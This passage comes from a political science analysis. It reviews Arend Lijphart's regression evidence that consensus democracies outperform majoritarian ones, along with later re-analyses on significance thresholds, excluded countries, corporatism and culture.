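| Corruption perceptions index (0–10), 2010 | 0.477 | 0.95 better | 35 | 5% |
| Annual growth per person, 1981–2009 | 0.074 | 0.15 points better | 28 | None |
| Annual growth per person, 1991–2009 | −0.151 | 0.30 points worse | 31 | None |
| Consumer price inflation, 1981–2009 | −1.477 | 2.95 points better | 26 | 5% |
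| Economy-wide inflation, 1981–2009 | −1.497 | 2.99 points better | 27 | 5% |
| Consumer price inflation, 1991–2009 | −1.483 | 2.97 points better | 30 | 1% |
| Economy-wide inflation, 1991–2009 | −1.401 | 2.80 points better | 30 | 1% |
| Unemployment, 1981–2009 | −1.792 | 3.58 points better | 20 | 5% |
| Unemployment, 1991–2009 | −0.802 | 1.60 points better | 29 | None |
| Budget balance, 2000–2008 | 0.351 | 0.70 better | 22 | None |
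| Budget balance, 2003–2007 | 0.477 | 0.95 better | 28 | None |
| Heritage economic freedom index (0–100), 2009–10 | 0.418 | 0.84 better | 36 | None |
| Fraser economic freedom index (0–10), 2008 | 0.004 | 0.01 better | 36 | None |

Consensus democracies come out ahead on sixteen of the seventeen measures, and nine of those sixteen results are significant. Many of the measures overlap, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Four of the nine significant results are for inflation, using two price indexes over two periods that mostly coincide, and two are for corruption. The remaining three are for government effectiveness, the rule of law and unemployment in the longer period. Lijphart concedes that economic freedom doesn't itself measure how well an economy is managed, but he included it because many economists think long-term growth depends on it.

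Consensus democracies look less corrupt on both corruption indexes, by almost one point out of ten on the index from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. This is the most surprising of the results, because coalition governments depend on deals, and it would be reasonable to expect some of those deals to be corrupt.

The first four rows of the table come from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which Lijphart considers his best measures. They cover far more of what governments do than inflation or unemployment can, but they are based on perceptions. The World Bank now builds them from 35 sources, including expert assessments and surveys of households and firms. An expert's rating of a country's courts may partly reflect the country's general reputation, and controlling for development removes only some of that effect. The World Bank has also recalculated the scores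 back to 1996, so repeating the analysis with today's figures might produce somewhat different coefficients.

The inflation result doesn't have this problem, and it is the most consistent of the economic findings. All four coefficients are close to −1.5 after Lijphart removes Israel and Uruguay, which both had episodes of inflation above 100 percent a year. The unemployment result is more fragile. Only twenty countries had usable data for the longer period. In the shorter period, with twenty-nine countries, the estimated gap is less than half as large and is no longer significant.

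Growth is the only outcome on which majoritarian democracies have any lead, and which type leads depends on the period. The coefficient for 1991 to 2009 has a standard error of about 0.19, so a conventional 95 percent range for the gap runs from about 1.1 points a year in favor of majoritarian democracies to about 0.5 points in favor of consensus democracies. One extra point of growth a year makes a country about a fifth richer after twenty years, so the data can't establish that the two types grow equally fast or rule out a difference that people would care about a great deal.

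In the 1999 edition, Lijphart also found lower inflation and slightly lower unemployment in consensus democracies, with mixed results for growth. The case that consensus democracies govern better looks stronger in the 2012 edition largely because he added the governance ratings.

### Riots, terrorism and political stability

Consensus democracies do better on all five of Lijphart's measures of violence, and all five results are statistically significant. Two of the measures are expert ratings. On the Worldwide Governance Indicators' political stability scale, the coefficient is 0.189 across 34 countries, a gap of almost 0.4 points. This is the only one of the five results that is significant at the 1 percent level. On the International Country Risk Guide's twelve-point rating of internal conflict risk, the coefficient is 0.346 across 32 countries, a gap of about 0.7 points.

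The other three use counts of events. An index that weights revolutions and guerrilla warfare more heavily than riots has coefficients of −105.0 for 1981 to 2009 (30 countries) and −119.7 for 1990 to 2009 (33 countries). The coefficient for deaths from domestic terrorism between 1985 and 2010 is −2.357 (33 countries).

Larger countries have more riots, so Lijphart controlled for population when he compared the raw counts of violence. When he tried dividing the counts by population instead, India had the sixth-lowest conflict score of thirty-three countries and peaceful Iceland had the ninth-highest, because a single demonstration counts for a lot among 300,000 people. Violence is hard to count well, so he puts more weight on the two expert ratings. This seems right, although those ratings share the weaknesses of the governance ratings.

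India and Israel are missing from all five regressions, and the United Kingdom is missing from the three that use event counts. Leaving out India and Israel helps the case for consensus democracy, because both are violent and on the consensus side of the scale, but leaving out the United Kingdom hurts it. These are three of the countries where sharing power between hostile groups matters most. Without them, the analysis mostly compares fairly peaceful democracies with very peaceful ones. The results are reasonable evidence about riots and political stability in countries such as Denmark and Jamaica, but weak evidence about how to prevent a civil war.

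### Who gets represented

The case for consensus democracy is much stronger on representation. In *The Quality of Democracy and a “Kinder, Gentler” Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) uses nineteen indicators of democratic quality. Consensus democracy is linked to better results on all nineteen. Every link is significant at the 10 percent level or better, and ten are significant at the 1 percent level. He notes that removing the controls for development and population would make the links look even stronger, but that this would be misleading.

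| Outcome | Coefficient | Estimated gap for consensus democracies | Countries | Significance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and accountability (−2.5 to 2.5), 1996–2009 | 0.086 | 0.17 higher | 36 | 5% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit democracy index (0–10), 2006–10 | 0.262 | 0.52 higher | 34 | 1% |
| Women in parliament, 1990 | 4.764 | 9.5 points higher | 36 | 1% |
| Women in parliament, 2010 | 4.459 | 8.9 points higher | 36 | 1% |
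| Women in cabinet, 1995 | 3.398 | 6.8 points higher | 36 | 5% |
| Women in cabinet, 2008 | 4.062 | 8.1 points higher | 36 | 5% |
| Gender inequality index (0–1), 2008 | −0.038 | 0.08 lower | 35 | 1% |
| Income of richest 10% relative to poorest 10%, around 2000 | −2.598 | 5.2 lower | 29 | 1% |
| Income of richest 20% relative to poorest 20%, around 2000 | −1.230 | 2.5 lower | 29 | 1% |
| Gini index of income inequality (0–100), around 2000 | −3.445 | 6.9 lower | 30 | 1% |
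| Turnout, 1981–2010 | 3.185 | 6.4 points higher | 36 | 10% |
| Turnout where voting is voluntary, 1981–2010 | 3.155 | 6.3 points higher | 31 | 10% |
| Satisfaction with democracy, 1995–96 | 6.537 | 13.1 points higher | 17 | 10% |
| Satisfaction with democracy, 2005–7 | 3.888 | 7.8 points higher | 19 | 10% |

The other five indicators are the components of the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which covers elections, the functioning of government, participation, political culture and civil liberties. Their coefficients run from 0.100 for elections to 0.466 for participation, across 33 or 34 countries. These results overlap too, because the overall index is the average of its five components, and the participation component includes women's share of seats in the legislature, which Lijphart also counts separately.

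The results for women are among the most solid in the book because they rest on simple counts, cover all thirty-six countries and held up over two decades. Between 1990 and 2010, women's average share of parliamentary seats rose from 12.0 to 24.9 percent, partly because some parties and legislatures adopted quotas, but the gap between the two types of democracy stayed at about nine points. Proportional elections are a plausible cause of the gap. A party that presents a list of ten candidates has a reason to include women, while a party that nominates one person per district can choose a man each time. Women's share of seats is a much weaker proxy for how ethnic or religious minorities fare, though.

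Lijphart also uses income inequality as a proxy for political equality, because money buys political influence. On the Gini index, 0 means that everyone has the same income and 100 means that one person has all of it. Denmark scores 24.7 and the United States 40.8. Lijphart's text puts the gap between consensus and majoritarian democracies at more than nine points, but doubling his coefficient gives about seven. That is still large, nearly half the difference between Denmark and the United States. However, a country's income distribution also depends on its taxes, schools, unions and history, and his controls capture few of these.

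Consensus democracies' advantage in turnout is less certain. Switzerland, which has the highest consensus score, has the lowest turnout of the thirty-six countries, at 38.3 percent, and majoritarian Malta has the highest, at 95 percent. Lijphart argues that the Swiss, like the Americans, vote less because they are asked to vote so often. When he controls for the frequency of elections and for compulsory voting, consensus democracies' estimated advantage rises to more than seven percentage points and becomes significant at the 5 percent level. The adjustment is sensible but depends heavily on two unusual countries.

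Satisfaction with democracy is the outcome that comes closest to measuring whether people feel the system works for them, but the evidence on it is thin. The 1995–96 survey covers seventeen countries after Lijphart drops Italy, where only 19 percent of people were satisfied. With Italy included, the result is not statistically significant even at the 10 percent level. The 2005–7 survey covers nineteen countries and asks instead how democratically people think their country is governed. Only 30.1 percent of the Dutch gave a high rating, compared with 33.3 percent of the British. Lijphart advises caution about both results, but fairly points out that they agree even though the surveys used different questions and partly different countries. However, both results rely on national averages, which don't show whether minorities are satisfied.

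A traditional argument for majoritarian democracy is that when a single party governs, voters know whom to blame and can vote it out. Lijphart accepts this for countries with almost pure two-party competition, such as Barbados. He replies that elsewhere a governing party can stay in power even though most people voted against it, as every re-elected British government since 1945 has done. He adds that cabinets change more often in consensus democracies, though he admits that the changes are usually partial. The democracy ratings include some questions about accountability, but none of the nineteen indicators directly measures how easily voters can remove a party from power.

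### Welfare, prisons and foreign aid

Lijphart borrows the phrase "kinder, gentler" from a 1988 speech by George H. W. Bush to describe the policies he associates with consensus democracy. He finds this association on all eight of his indicators, and all eight results are statistically significant, seven of them at the 5 percent level or better.

In 2005, the average consensus democracy spent about 4.7 percent of national income more on social programs, after taxes on benefits, than the average majoritarian democracy (coefficient 2.372, 22 countries). Including private benefits that the state requires hardly changes the coefficient (2.382, 22 countries). Consensus democracies also scored about six points higher on a 100-point index of environmental performance in 2010 (3.147, 34 countries).

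Consensus democracies imprisoned almost 60 fewer people per 100,000 in 2010 (coefficient −29.566, 35 countries). This comparison excludes the United States because its rate of 743 per 100,000 is about twice that of the next-highest country. Consensus democracies were also less likely to use the death penalty, with a coefficient of −0.231 on a scale from 0 for abolition to 2 for active use (36 countries). They gave more foreign aid, by about 0.27 percent of national income in 1990 (0.137, 21 countries) and 0.17 percent in 2005 (0.085, 22 countries). As a percentage of defense spending, their aid in 2005 was more than 16 percentage points higher (8.328, 21 countries).

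Whether these results count as better performance depends on what someone wants from a government. A voter who favors low taxes and long prison sentences could see them as worse. Lijphart acknowledges this when he writes that most democrats, though not necessarily all, will find these qualities attractive.

It is also doubtful that the institutions caused the policies. Eight of the thirty-six democracies still used the death penalty in 2010, and seven of those eight had once been under British rule. Those seven may have kept it as part of an inherited legal tradition, regardless of their type of cabinet. Lijphart (2012), in *Conclusions and Recommendations*, considers a community-minded culture the more plausible cause of the kinder policies as a whole.

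### The missing effect of formal checks

The results so far concern the executives-parties dimension. Lijphart ran all forty-nine regressions again with the federal-unitary dimension, and he considers the effects too weak to support a conclusion for either side. Of the twenty-two results for governance, the economy and violence, only one was significant, a lower risk of internal conflict, and only at the 10 percent level. Chance alone would produce about two such results on average in twenty-two tests. On the quality of democracy, federal-style systems did worse on more indicators than they did better. On welfare, prisons and aid, they did better on five indicators and worse on three.

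The federal-unitary dimension contains the formal safeguards that many people have in mind when they talk about limiting the majority, such as courts that can strike down laws and constitutions that only a supermajority can amend. Lijphart's favorable results come from the other dimension, which includes coalition cabinets and proportional elections, so they don't support a two-thirds rule or a stronger constitutional court.

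Finding no effect doesn't show that such safeguards are useless. The score averages five institutions, so a benefit from one could cancel out harm from another. Constitutional safeguards are also partly meant to stop a government from entrenching itself, and Lijphart's sample includes only countries that had stayed democratic for more than twenty years. It therefore leaves out countries where a government succeeded in entrenching itself, with or without a strong court. The study shows only that, among lasting democracies, those with more formal checks did not govern noticeably better or worse than those with fewer.

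An earlier exception disappeared in the 2012 edition. In 1999, Lijphart found that the average federal-style democracy had almost 4.8 points less inflation a year between 1980 and 1993. This made sense because independent central banks are part of the dimension and exist largely to control inflation. The exception may have disappeared because in 2012 Lijphart used inflation data up to 2009 but measured central bank independence only up to 1994. He stopped there because the euro and other international arrangements then changed what central banks were. On a scale from 0 to 1, average independence rose from 0.37 before 1995 to 0.56 afterwards, and Italy's rose from 0.28 to 0.86. For much of the period, Italy therefore counts as having a weak central bank even though it had one of the most independent in the sample.

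### What Lijphart concluded

Lijphart's main conclusion about governing is that majoritarian democracies are clearly not superior at providing good governance, managing the economy or keeping the peace. He thinks it debatable whether the evidence shows that consensus democracies are generally better at making policy, since the results for unemployment, budgets and economic freedom are relatively weak. This is a sensible reading of his tables. But he also calls the error of the old view, that majoritarian democracies govern better, "proven beyond any doubt", which is too strong. The growth regression, with thirty-one countries, doesn't rule out a majoritarian advantage of a full percentage point a year.

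Lijphart is much more confident about representation, where he finds a "big and highly favorable difference" on almost all the indicators. The evidence supports him well on women's representation but not on satisfaction, where the data cover fewer than twenty countries and the results are significant only at the 10 percent level.

Lijphart's final chapter combines the two sets of findings. If consensus democracies represent people better and govern at least as well, there is no trade-off between good representation and effective government, a result he calls "almost too good to be true". He therefore recommends consensus democracy to any country writing its first democratic constitution or considering reform. He thinks the advice is most urgent for deeply divided societies but also relevant for homogeneous ones.

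That recommendation is hard to put into practice, because the regressions estimate the effect of a whole package of features, and a constitution can't order parties to form broad coalitions or employers to bargain with unions. Lijphart proposes proportional elections and parliamentary government, because nearly all of the countries with both are on the consensus side of his scale. To calm fears of instability, he suggests an electoral threshold, which can keep very small parties out of parliament, and a rule borrowed from Germany that lets parliament dismiss a cabinet only by electing a new one at the same time.

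The two institutions usually lead to the other features of consensus democracy, but not always. Spain and Greece have both and are still on the majoritarian side, which Lijphart attributes to electoral systems that are proportional mostly in name. Malta is harder to explain, because its elections are among the most proportional of the thirty-six democracies, yet it had two parties and only one-party governments between 1981 and 2010.

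## Re-analyses of Lijphart's data

Most of Lijphart's critics accept his data but dispute his analysis. The simplest dispute is over his threshold for statistical significance. Readers can check this because Lijphart reported a t-value and the number of countries for each of his forty-nine regressions on the executives-parties dimension.

### A stricter test of significance

Lijphart marks 41 of the 49 results as significant, using one-tailed tests and a 10 percent threshold. Political scientists usually use a two-tailed test at 5 percent, which requires a larger t-value.

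That value depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of countries minus the number of quantities the regression estimates. Most of Lijphart's regressions estimate four: a baseline, and one slope each for consensus democracy, development and population. The regression for government effectiveness has 36 countries and so 32 degrees of freedom, and its t-value of 1.75 falls short of the required 2.04. The required t-value is higher when there are fewer countries. It is 2.12 for unemployment between 1981 and 2009, where Lijphart had twenty. The violence regressions lose one more degree of freedom because they also control for social divisions.

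| Outcomes | Regressions | One-tailed, 10% (Lijphart's rule) | One-tailed, 5% | Two-tailed, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and the economy | 17 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Violence | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Quality of democracy | 19 | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| Welfare, environment, prisons and aid | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 41 | 34 | 20 |

Under the stricter test, 20 of the 49 results remain significant. Lowering the threshold to 5 percent eliminates seven of the 21 lost results, and switching to two-tailed tests eliminates the other fourteen. The four results that remain significant in the first row are all for inflation. None of the governance ratings in that row remains significant, although the rule of law and control of corruption come close, each with a two-tailed probability of about 6 percent.

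Whether a two-tailed test is right depends on the outcome being measured. On governing, the conventional view was that majoritarian democracies do better, so the test should allow for a result in that direction. On representation, even proponents of the conventional view accepted that consensus democracies have the advantage. A one-tailed test is easier to defend there, and with it 14 of the 19 results are significant at 5 percent. The two results on satisfaction with democracy and the two on turnout are not significant at 5 percent under either test.

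However, no threshold should carry too much weight. Lijphart has two nearly identical measures of social spending, with t-values of 2.092 and 2.110. The threshold is 2.101, so only the second passes.

A failed test also does little to weaken Lijphart's more cautious conclusion, that majoritarian democracies do not govern better. For government effectiveness, the 95 percent range for the gap runs from 0.04 points in favor of majoritarian democracies to 0.53 points in favor of consensus democracies. That doesn't establish that consensus democracies do better, but any majoritarian advantage within the range is tiny. Support for his conclusion is weaker on unemployment between 1991 and 2009, where the range runs from 4.3 points in favor of consensus democracies to 1.1 points in favor of majoritarian ones.

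Chance is a poor explanation for the twenty results that pass the stricter test, taken as a group. If consensus democracy were unrelated to all 49 outcomes, about two or three results would pass on average, and only half of those would favor consensus democracy. All twenty favor it, as do 48 of the 49 coefficients overall. The exception is growth between 1991 and 2009.

But the 49 regressions amount to far fewer than 49 separate pieces of evidence. The twenty surviving results include four measures of inflation, three of income inequality, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index along with four of its five components. They cover about seven subjects: inflation, violence, ratings of democracy, the position of women, income inequality, social spending and imprisonment. Every regression also uses the same thirty-six countries and consensus scores. If Denmark, Sweden and Finland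 do well for some reason unrelated to their cabinets, that reason will inflate many of the results.

### The countries left out

The violence results hold up fairly well in the recount, but they depend on which countries Lijphart removed. He dropped India and Israel because their ratings were so far from those of the other countries. On the World Bank's scale for political stability, India scores −0.89 and Israel −1.07. The only other countries below zero are Jamaica at −0.23 and Argentina at −0.09. Lijphart adds that it is hard to separate domestic from international violence in Israel. He left the United Kingdom out of the three regressions that use event counts because its high numbers came largely from what he calls the "special problem" of Northern Ireland.

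These are real difficulties, and a conclusion about democracies in general shouldn't depend on two extreme countries. The worry is that Lijphart chose which countries to drop by looking at the outcome he wanted to explain. If doctors tested a blood pressure drug and then removed the patients with the highest readings, they would learn little about the people who most needed it. An extreme rating may also be unsurprising. India is huge, relatively poor and deeply divided, and the regression already controls for all three, so what matters is whether India is more violent than expected for such a country. Northern Ireland is hardly a special problem for this theory, since its decades of one-party Protestant rule are a standard example of what majority rule can do to a minority.

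Lijphart's choices across the book don't fit the suspicion that he dropped whatever hurt his case. The table lists the main exclusions and which way each probably pushes the result, judging by the country's place on the scale and its record.

| Country | Outcome | Side of the scale | Effect of dropping it on the case for consensus democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Israel | Violence | Consensus | Helps |
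| Israel and Uruguay | Inflation | Consensus | Helps |
| Israel | Civil liberties | Consensus | Helps |
| Italy | Satisfaction with democracy, 1995–96 | Consensus | Helps |
| United Kingdom | Counts of violent events | Majoritarian | Hurts |
| United States | Imprisonment | Majoritarian | Hurts |
| Botswana | Ratios of rich to poor incomes | Majoritarian | Hurts |
| Norway | Budget balance | Consensus | Hurts |

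It is better to print results both with and without the unusual cases. Lijphart reported that one result was no longer significant when he put Italy back, but he printed the violence results only without India and Israel. Readers therefore can't tell how much of consensus democracies' apparent advantage in keeping the peace would remain if those two countries were included.

*Kinder, Gentler, Safer?*, an article in *Studies in Conflict & Terrorism*, re-examines the claim by Lijphart and the political scientist Matt Qvortrup that consensus democracies suffer fewer deaths from domestic terrorism because inclusion reduces the grievances behind it. The article argues that this theory has important gaps, that the coding of cases is problematic and that the statistical results are not robust. Lijphart's terrorism result is also one of the two violence results that fail the two-tailed test, so it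 is probably the weakest support for the claim that consensus democracies are more peaceful.

### Coalitions or corporatism?

A more damaging objection is that the good results associated with the consensus package come from only one of its five parts, corporatism. It isn't obvious why corporatism belongs in the package. The other four measures form a chain, in which proportional elections tend to produce many parties and many parties tend to produce coalition cabinets, but nothing in that chain leads to corporatist wage bargaining. Lijphart concedes that there is no structural connection and suggests that a consensus-minded culture explains why corporatism occurs alongside the other four. Some scholars consider corporatism a majoritarian feature, because it gives a few large associations a monopoly over bargaining.

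In the 1990s, Lijphart and his co-author Markus Crepaz defended grouping corporatism with the other measures mainly by pointing out how closely it correlates with them. In the 2012 data, those correlations range from 0.51 to 0.71. But features that occur in the same countries can have quite different effects. The difference matters to reformers, who can change an election law much more easily than the way employers and unions bargain.

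Two early studies separated the effects of corporatism from those of consensus democracy. *The Implications of Institutional Design for Macroeconomic Performance* (Anderson 2001) examined inflation and unemployment in eighteen rich democracies between 1970 and 1990. Corporatism and central bank independence accounted for most of the advantage that Lijphart had credited to consensus democracy. After controlling for both, Anderson found that the core elements of consensus democracy were associated with higher inflation and unemployment. *The effects of negotiation democracy* (Armingeon 2002) covered twenty-two rich democracies from 1971 to 1996. Corporatism reduced inflation and unemployment and was associated with a larger welfare state, while consociational democracy was neither better nor worse than majoritarian democracy at governing.

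Lijphart replied to Armingeon in *Negotiation democracy versus consensus democracy* (2002) that their conclusions were very similar. His first dimension combines consociationalism and corporatism, so in his view a finding that favors corporatism supports his claims about the whole dimension. This is a fair defense of the combination, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to adopt coalition government without corporatism. Lijphart also credits consociationalism with benefits that Armingeon does not in his own summary.

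Neither study used Lijphart's countries, period or control variables, so neither was a direct test of his regressions. Giuliani (2016) ran a direct test in *Patterns of democracy reconsidered*. He kept Lijphart's 2012 data, controls and one-tailed tests and changed only the consensus score, which he split into corporatism and the other four measures. The table gives eight of his twelve outcomes. Positive numbers are better for every outcome except inflation and unemployment, where negative numbers are better.

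| Outcome | All five measures together | The other four measures | Corporatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Rule of law | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Control of corruption | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| Political stability | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Consumer price inflation, 1991–2009 | −1.49 | −1.42 | −0.38 |
| Unemployment, 1991–2009 | −0.78 | 0.50 | −1.47 |
| Budget balance, 2000–2008 | 0.35 | −0.52 | 1.04 |
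| Economist Intelligence Unit democracy index | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

For government effectiveness, the coefficient on the four political measures falls from 0.12 to −0.06, while the coefficient on corporatism is 0.23. The pattern is similar for corruption and unemployment. Inflation is the exception, because the political measures keep nearly all of their estimated effect, although with more uncertainty. The result for the democracy index is the most surprising, because the index rates things like elections and civil liberties, which one would expect to depend more on parties and parliaments than on wage bargaining.

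The split also makes every estimate less precise. Corporatism and the combined score for the other four measures have a correlation of about 0.70, so a regression can separate their effects only by using countries where they diverge. Italy is one, with coalition governments, little corporatism and a low rating for effectiveness. The 95 percent range for the political measures' effect on government effectiveness now runs from −0.28 to 0.16, which still includes Lijphart's original 0.12. Giuliani's results therefore don't demonstrate that coalitions and proportional elections have an effect of their own, but they don't rule one out either. Only two of his twelve results for corporatism, those for government effectiveness and control of corruption, pass the same strict test as Lijphart's, significance at 5 percent with two tails.

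Giuliani himself found that they are fragile in another way. Lijphart took his corporatism scores for twenty-four countries from the political scientist Alan Siaroff and filled in the other twelve himself. Scholars have proposed dozens of other measures of corporatism, some based on how unions and employers organise and others on how they bargain. Giuliani repeated the analysis with Siaroff's scores and five others, running seventy-two regressions (six measures for each of twelve outcomes). He used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing countries from the sample.

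Corporatism was associated with better outcomes in twelve of the seventy-two results and worse outcomes in seven. Seven of the twelve favorable results came from the measure Lijphart used. By Lucio Baccaro's measure, corporatist countries had less effective governments and more corruption. These comparisons are imperfect because the alternative measures cover only sixteen to twenty-six countries, so the sample changes along with the measure.

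With the alternative measures, the rest of the consensus package still shows no clear general benefit. Its four political measures were associated with significantly better results in seven regressions and significantly worse results in seven. Giuliani used Lijphart's lenient significance threshold, under which chance alone would produce about seven in each direction, although the regressions overlap too much for an exact comparison.

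In one of Giuliani's models, however, consensus democracies perform better. Whatever leads countries to choose their institutions might also affect how well they govern, so he tried to account for it. He sorted the countries into two groups by their scores on the four political measures, which exclude corporatism. He then estimated how likely each country was to be in the consensus group, given its social divisions and whether it had a British heritage, and used those estimates to compare how countries would be expected to perform under each type. The estimated advantage for consensus democracy was 0.53 points on government effectiveness (standard error 0.24), about twice the gap that Lijphart found.

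There are two good reasons to doubt this number. First, British heritage and social divisions are only two of the things that might shape a constitution, and Giuliani accepts that his model probably leaves some out. Second, the same method puts the consensus group almost 12 percentage points ahead on the budget balance. Lijphart dropped Norway as an extreme outlier because its surpluses averaged just over 14 percent, so an average difference of nearly that size between two ordinary groups of democracies is not believable. Such a large error on budgets suggests that the method may also be wrong about effectiveness.

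In the same model, corporatism was associated with more effective government and better budgets among the consensus countries. Among the majoritarian countries, it was associated with worse budgets and had no clear association with effectiveness. This suggests that corporatism helps only under consensus institutions. If so, Britain couldn't get Sweden's results by copying its wage bargaining while keeping one-party government. But each group is only part of an already small sample, and when Giuliani tested the interaction directly, it was not statistically significant.

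### Measuring the two dimensions with other data

The critics discussed so far used Lijphart's scores or something close to them. Coppedge (2018), in *Rethinking Consensus vs. Majoritarian Democracy*, asked whether the two dimensions still appear when someone else measures the institutions. He replaced Lijphart's indicators with conceptually similar ones, mostly from V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings of political institutions. He found three or four dimensions rather than two, and they changed with the sample of countries. He could reproduce the original two only with Lijphart's own data.

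Averaging five measures into a single consensus score makes sense if they tend to rise and fall together, as they do in Lijphart's data. If they don't, two countries can have the same score and little in common. One might have many parties and weak unions while the other has two parties and strong unions, and an average effect of "consensus democracy" would describe neither country. Coppedge concludes that the two concepts are not generally useful, though he thinks researchers could build simple indices of narrower concepts.

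His finding leaves Lijphart's regressions intact. Across the thirty-six countries, Lijphart's scores are still associated with lower inflation and more women in parliament, whatever the scores measure. But the finding makes the results harder to apply elsewhere, because anyone testing the theory in a country outside the sample has to measure that country with other data. Lijphart's cases are mostly old, rich democracies, and the two dimensions may simply describe how those countries developed.

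Another response is to keep Lijphart's data and sort countries into types, which the political scientist Manfred Schmidt does by using both of the original dimensions at once:

| | Unitary | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Britain | United States |
| Consensus | Northern European countries | Germany, Switzerland |

Schmidt admires Lijphart's book, but he thinks its focus on two worlds of democracy hides a difference between the successful consensus democracies. In the Nordic countries, parties share power in cabinets and parliaments, but the central government can act without much interference from states or regions. A unitary state is partly majoritarian, so the Nordic countries' success is not straightforward evidence for spreading power as widely as possible. Germany and Switzerland spread power more widely and have also done well. Lijphart's regressions could miss this difference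 because he tested one dimension at a time and did not examine whether coalition government works differently in a federation. That would be difficult to test with a sample of thirty-six, because some of the four types of democracy include few countries.

Giuliani also looked for combinations of conditions that go with effective government in rich democracies, and found several. One was being small, corporatist and consensual, like Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries in his comparison. Another was being large and majoritarian, like Britain, France and the United States. Highly developed small countries, such as Canada and New Zealand, did well under either system. Spain fitted the same description as Britain but had a less effective government, so these combinations don't guarantee effectiveness.

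Schmidt also points out that France is majoritarian, yet it has the highest social spending of the twenty-two countries Lijphart compares, at 30.4 percent of national income. Schmidt adds that Lijphart ignores which parties were in office, although social democrats and Christian democrats built much of the European welfare state. This second objection is weaker than it seems, because if proportional elections put those parties in government more often, controlling for the parties would hide some of the institutional effect that Lijphart wanted to measure.

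### Culture as a common cause

Lijphart himself raises the most serious objection to reading the welfare, prison and aid results as causal. He writes in his final chapter that an underlying "consensual and communitarian culture" more plausibly produces both the institutions and the gentler policies. He gives the same kind of explanation for the link between federalism and independent central banks.

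People who strongly prefer compromise and care about each other's welfare might choose proportional elections and also vote for generous benefits and short prison sentences. The elections would then seem to have caused the policies, even after controlling for development and population.

Economic circumstances could also create a misleading correlation between consensus institutions and low inflation. Lijphart cites work by Peter Katzenstein and Ronald Rogowski showing that small countries adopted proportional representation and corporatist practices to make up for their weak position in international trade. Exposure to trade might also have pushed those countries to keep inflation down. Population is a rough proxy for trade exposure, but small countries differ a lot in how much they trade. When Anderson controlled for economic openness directly, the core consensus institutions were still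 not associated with lower inflation.

Lijphart answers the cultural objection by arguing that culture and institutions influence each other. Institutions that make rivals work together may gradually make them less hostile. He points out that the Swiss fought five civil wars between the sixteenth century and the middle of the nineteenth, and that the Austrians fought a short, bloody one in 1934, so although both countries may have consensual cultures today, they plainly didn't always. He also notes that Belgium, India and Israel have consensus institutions without consensual cultures, so the culture doesn't have to come first.

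The Swiss and Austrian examples show that a political culture can change, but they don't show that power-sharing caused the change. Both countries also became much richer, and Austria went through Nazi rule, defeat and a ten-year occupation before it became a model of compromise.

Belgium, India and Israel are more informative, because they have consensus institutions without a consensual culture. If the institutions keep the peace by themselves, these three should be fairly peaceful for countries with their problems. But India and Israel are the two countries that Lijphart dropped from every violence regression, so his results provide almost no evidence on whether the institutions work without the culture. The high levels of violence in India and Israel might mean that the institutions do little without the culture, or that both countries would be worse off under majority rule.

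Lijphart also argues that the opposite mismatch, a consensual culture with majoritarian institutions, is common. He quotes several writers who describe a preference for long discussion and agreement in Asian and African political traditions, including in places where colonial rule left majoritarian institutions. If they are right, Botswana is a useful case, because it would combine a consensual culture with the most majoritarian institutions of the thirty-six democracies. It still uses the death penalty and, with a Gini index of 60.5, is the most unequal country in the comparison, as one would expect if institutions mattered more than culture. However, Botswana is also poorer than most of the other countries, and a general description of African traditions is weak evidence about the culture of any one country.

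## Larger samples and natural experiments

With only thirty-six countries, it is hard to separate the effects of Denmark's political system from the effects of everything else that distinguishes Denmark from Botswana. Some researchers have responded by adding countries and newer measures. Others have studied places that changed one of their rules, and compared each place with its own past. Adding countries makes a chance result less likely, but a consensual culture could still produce both the institutions and the outcomes. The second approach largely removes that worry, although reforms usually change only some of the institutions that make up consensus democracy.

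### More democracies and newer measures

Bernauer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2015), in *Taking the multidimensionality of democracy seriously*, compared thirty-three fairly rich democracies. Twenty-three are also in Lijphart's sample, and the other ten are post-communist countries such as Poland and Estonia. They measured institutions from 1997 to 2002 and outcomes from 2002 to 2007, which makes it a little less likely that the outcomes influenced the institutions. The outcomes come from the Democracy Barometer, a database that combines about a hundred indicators into scores for nine functions of a democracy. The four relevant here are representation, participation, transparency, and government capability, which covers a government's resources and the conditions for carrying out its decisions.

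Lijphart tested his two dimensions one at a time, whereas Bernauer and colleagues tested them in combination to check a theory by John Gerring and Strom Thacker. Gerring and Thacker think the best system brings many groups into parliament and the cabinet but then lets the national government act without obstruction from states, second chambers or courts. They call this "centripetal" democracy, and Sweden is a typical example. Horowitz uses almost the same name for a different idea, the elections across ethnic lines that he recommends.

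The table shows the predicted scores from the regression for four imaginary countries, each one standard deviation from the average on both dimensions. A country that is average on both has a predicted score of zero.

| Type of democracy | Real example | Representation | Government capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus and unitary | Sweden | +10.5 | +1.2 |
| Consensus and federal | Switzerland | +1.1 | +1.1 |
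| Majoritarian and unitary | United Kingdom | −4.2 | −0.5 |
| Majoritarian and federal | United States | −7.3 | −1.8 |

The gaps in representation are large. For a country that is average on the federal-unitary dimension, moving one standard deviation towards consensus democracy adds 5.8 points to the representation score, with a 95 percent range from 1.4 to 10.1. The score covers the position of women, the match between voters' and politicians' views, and whether rules restrict the inclusion of minorities. Bernauer and colleagues removed electoral disproportionality, which the score normally includes, because their measure of consensus democracy already partly reflects how proportional elections are.

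The evidence that a unitary state helps is weaker. The ranges for the federal-unitary dimension and for the interaction between the two dimensions both include zero. Sweden's type ranks first in the estimates, but its lead over Switzerland's type could be much smaller than the table shows.

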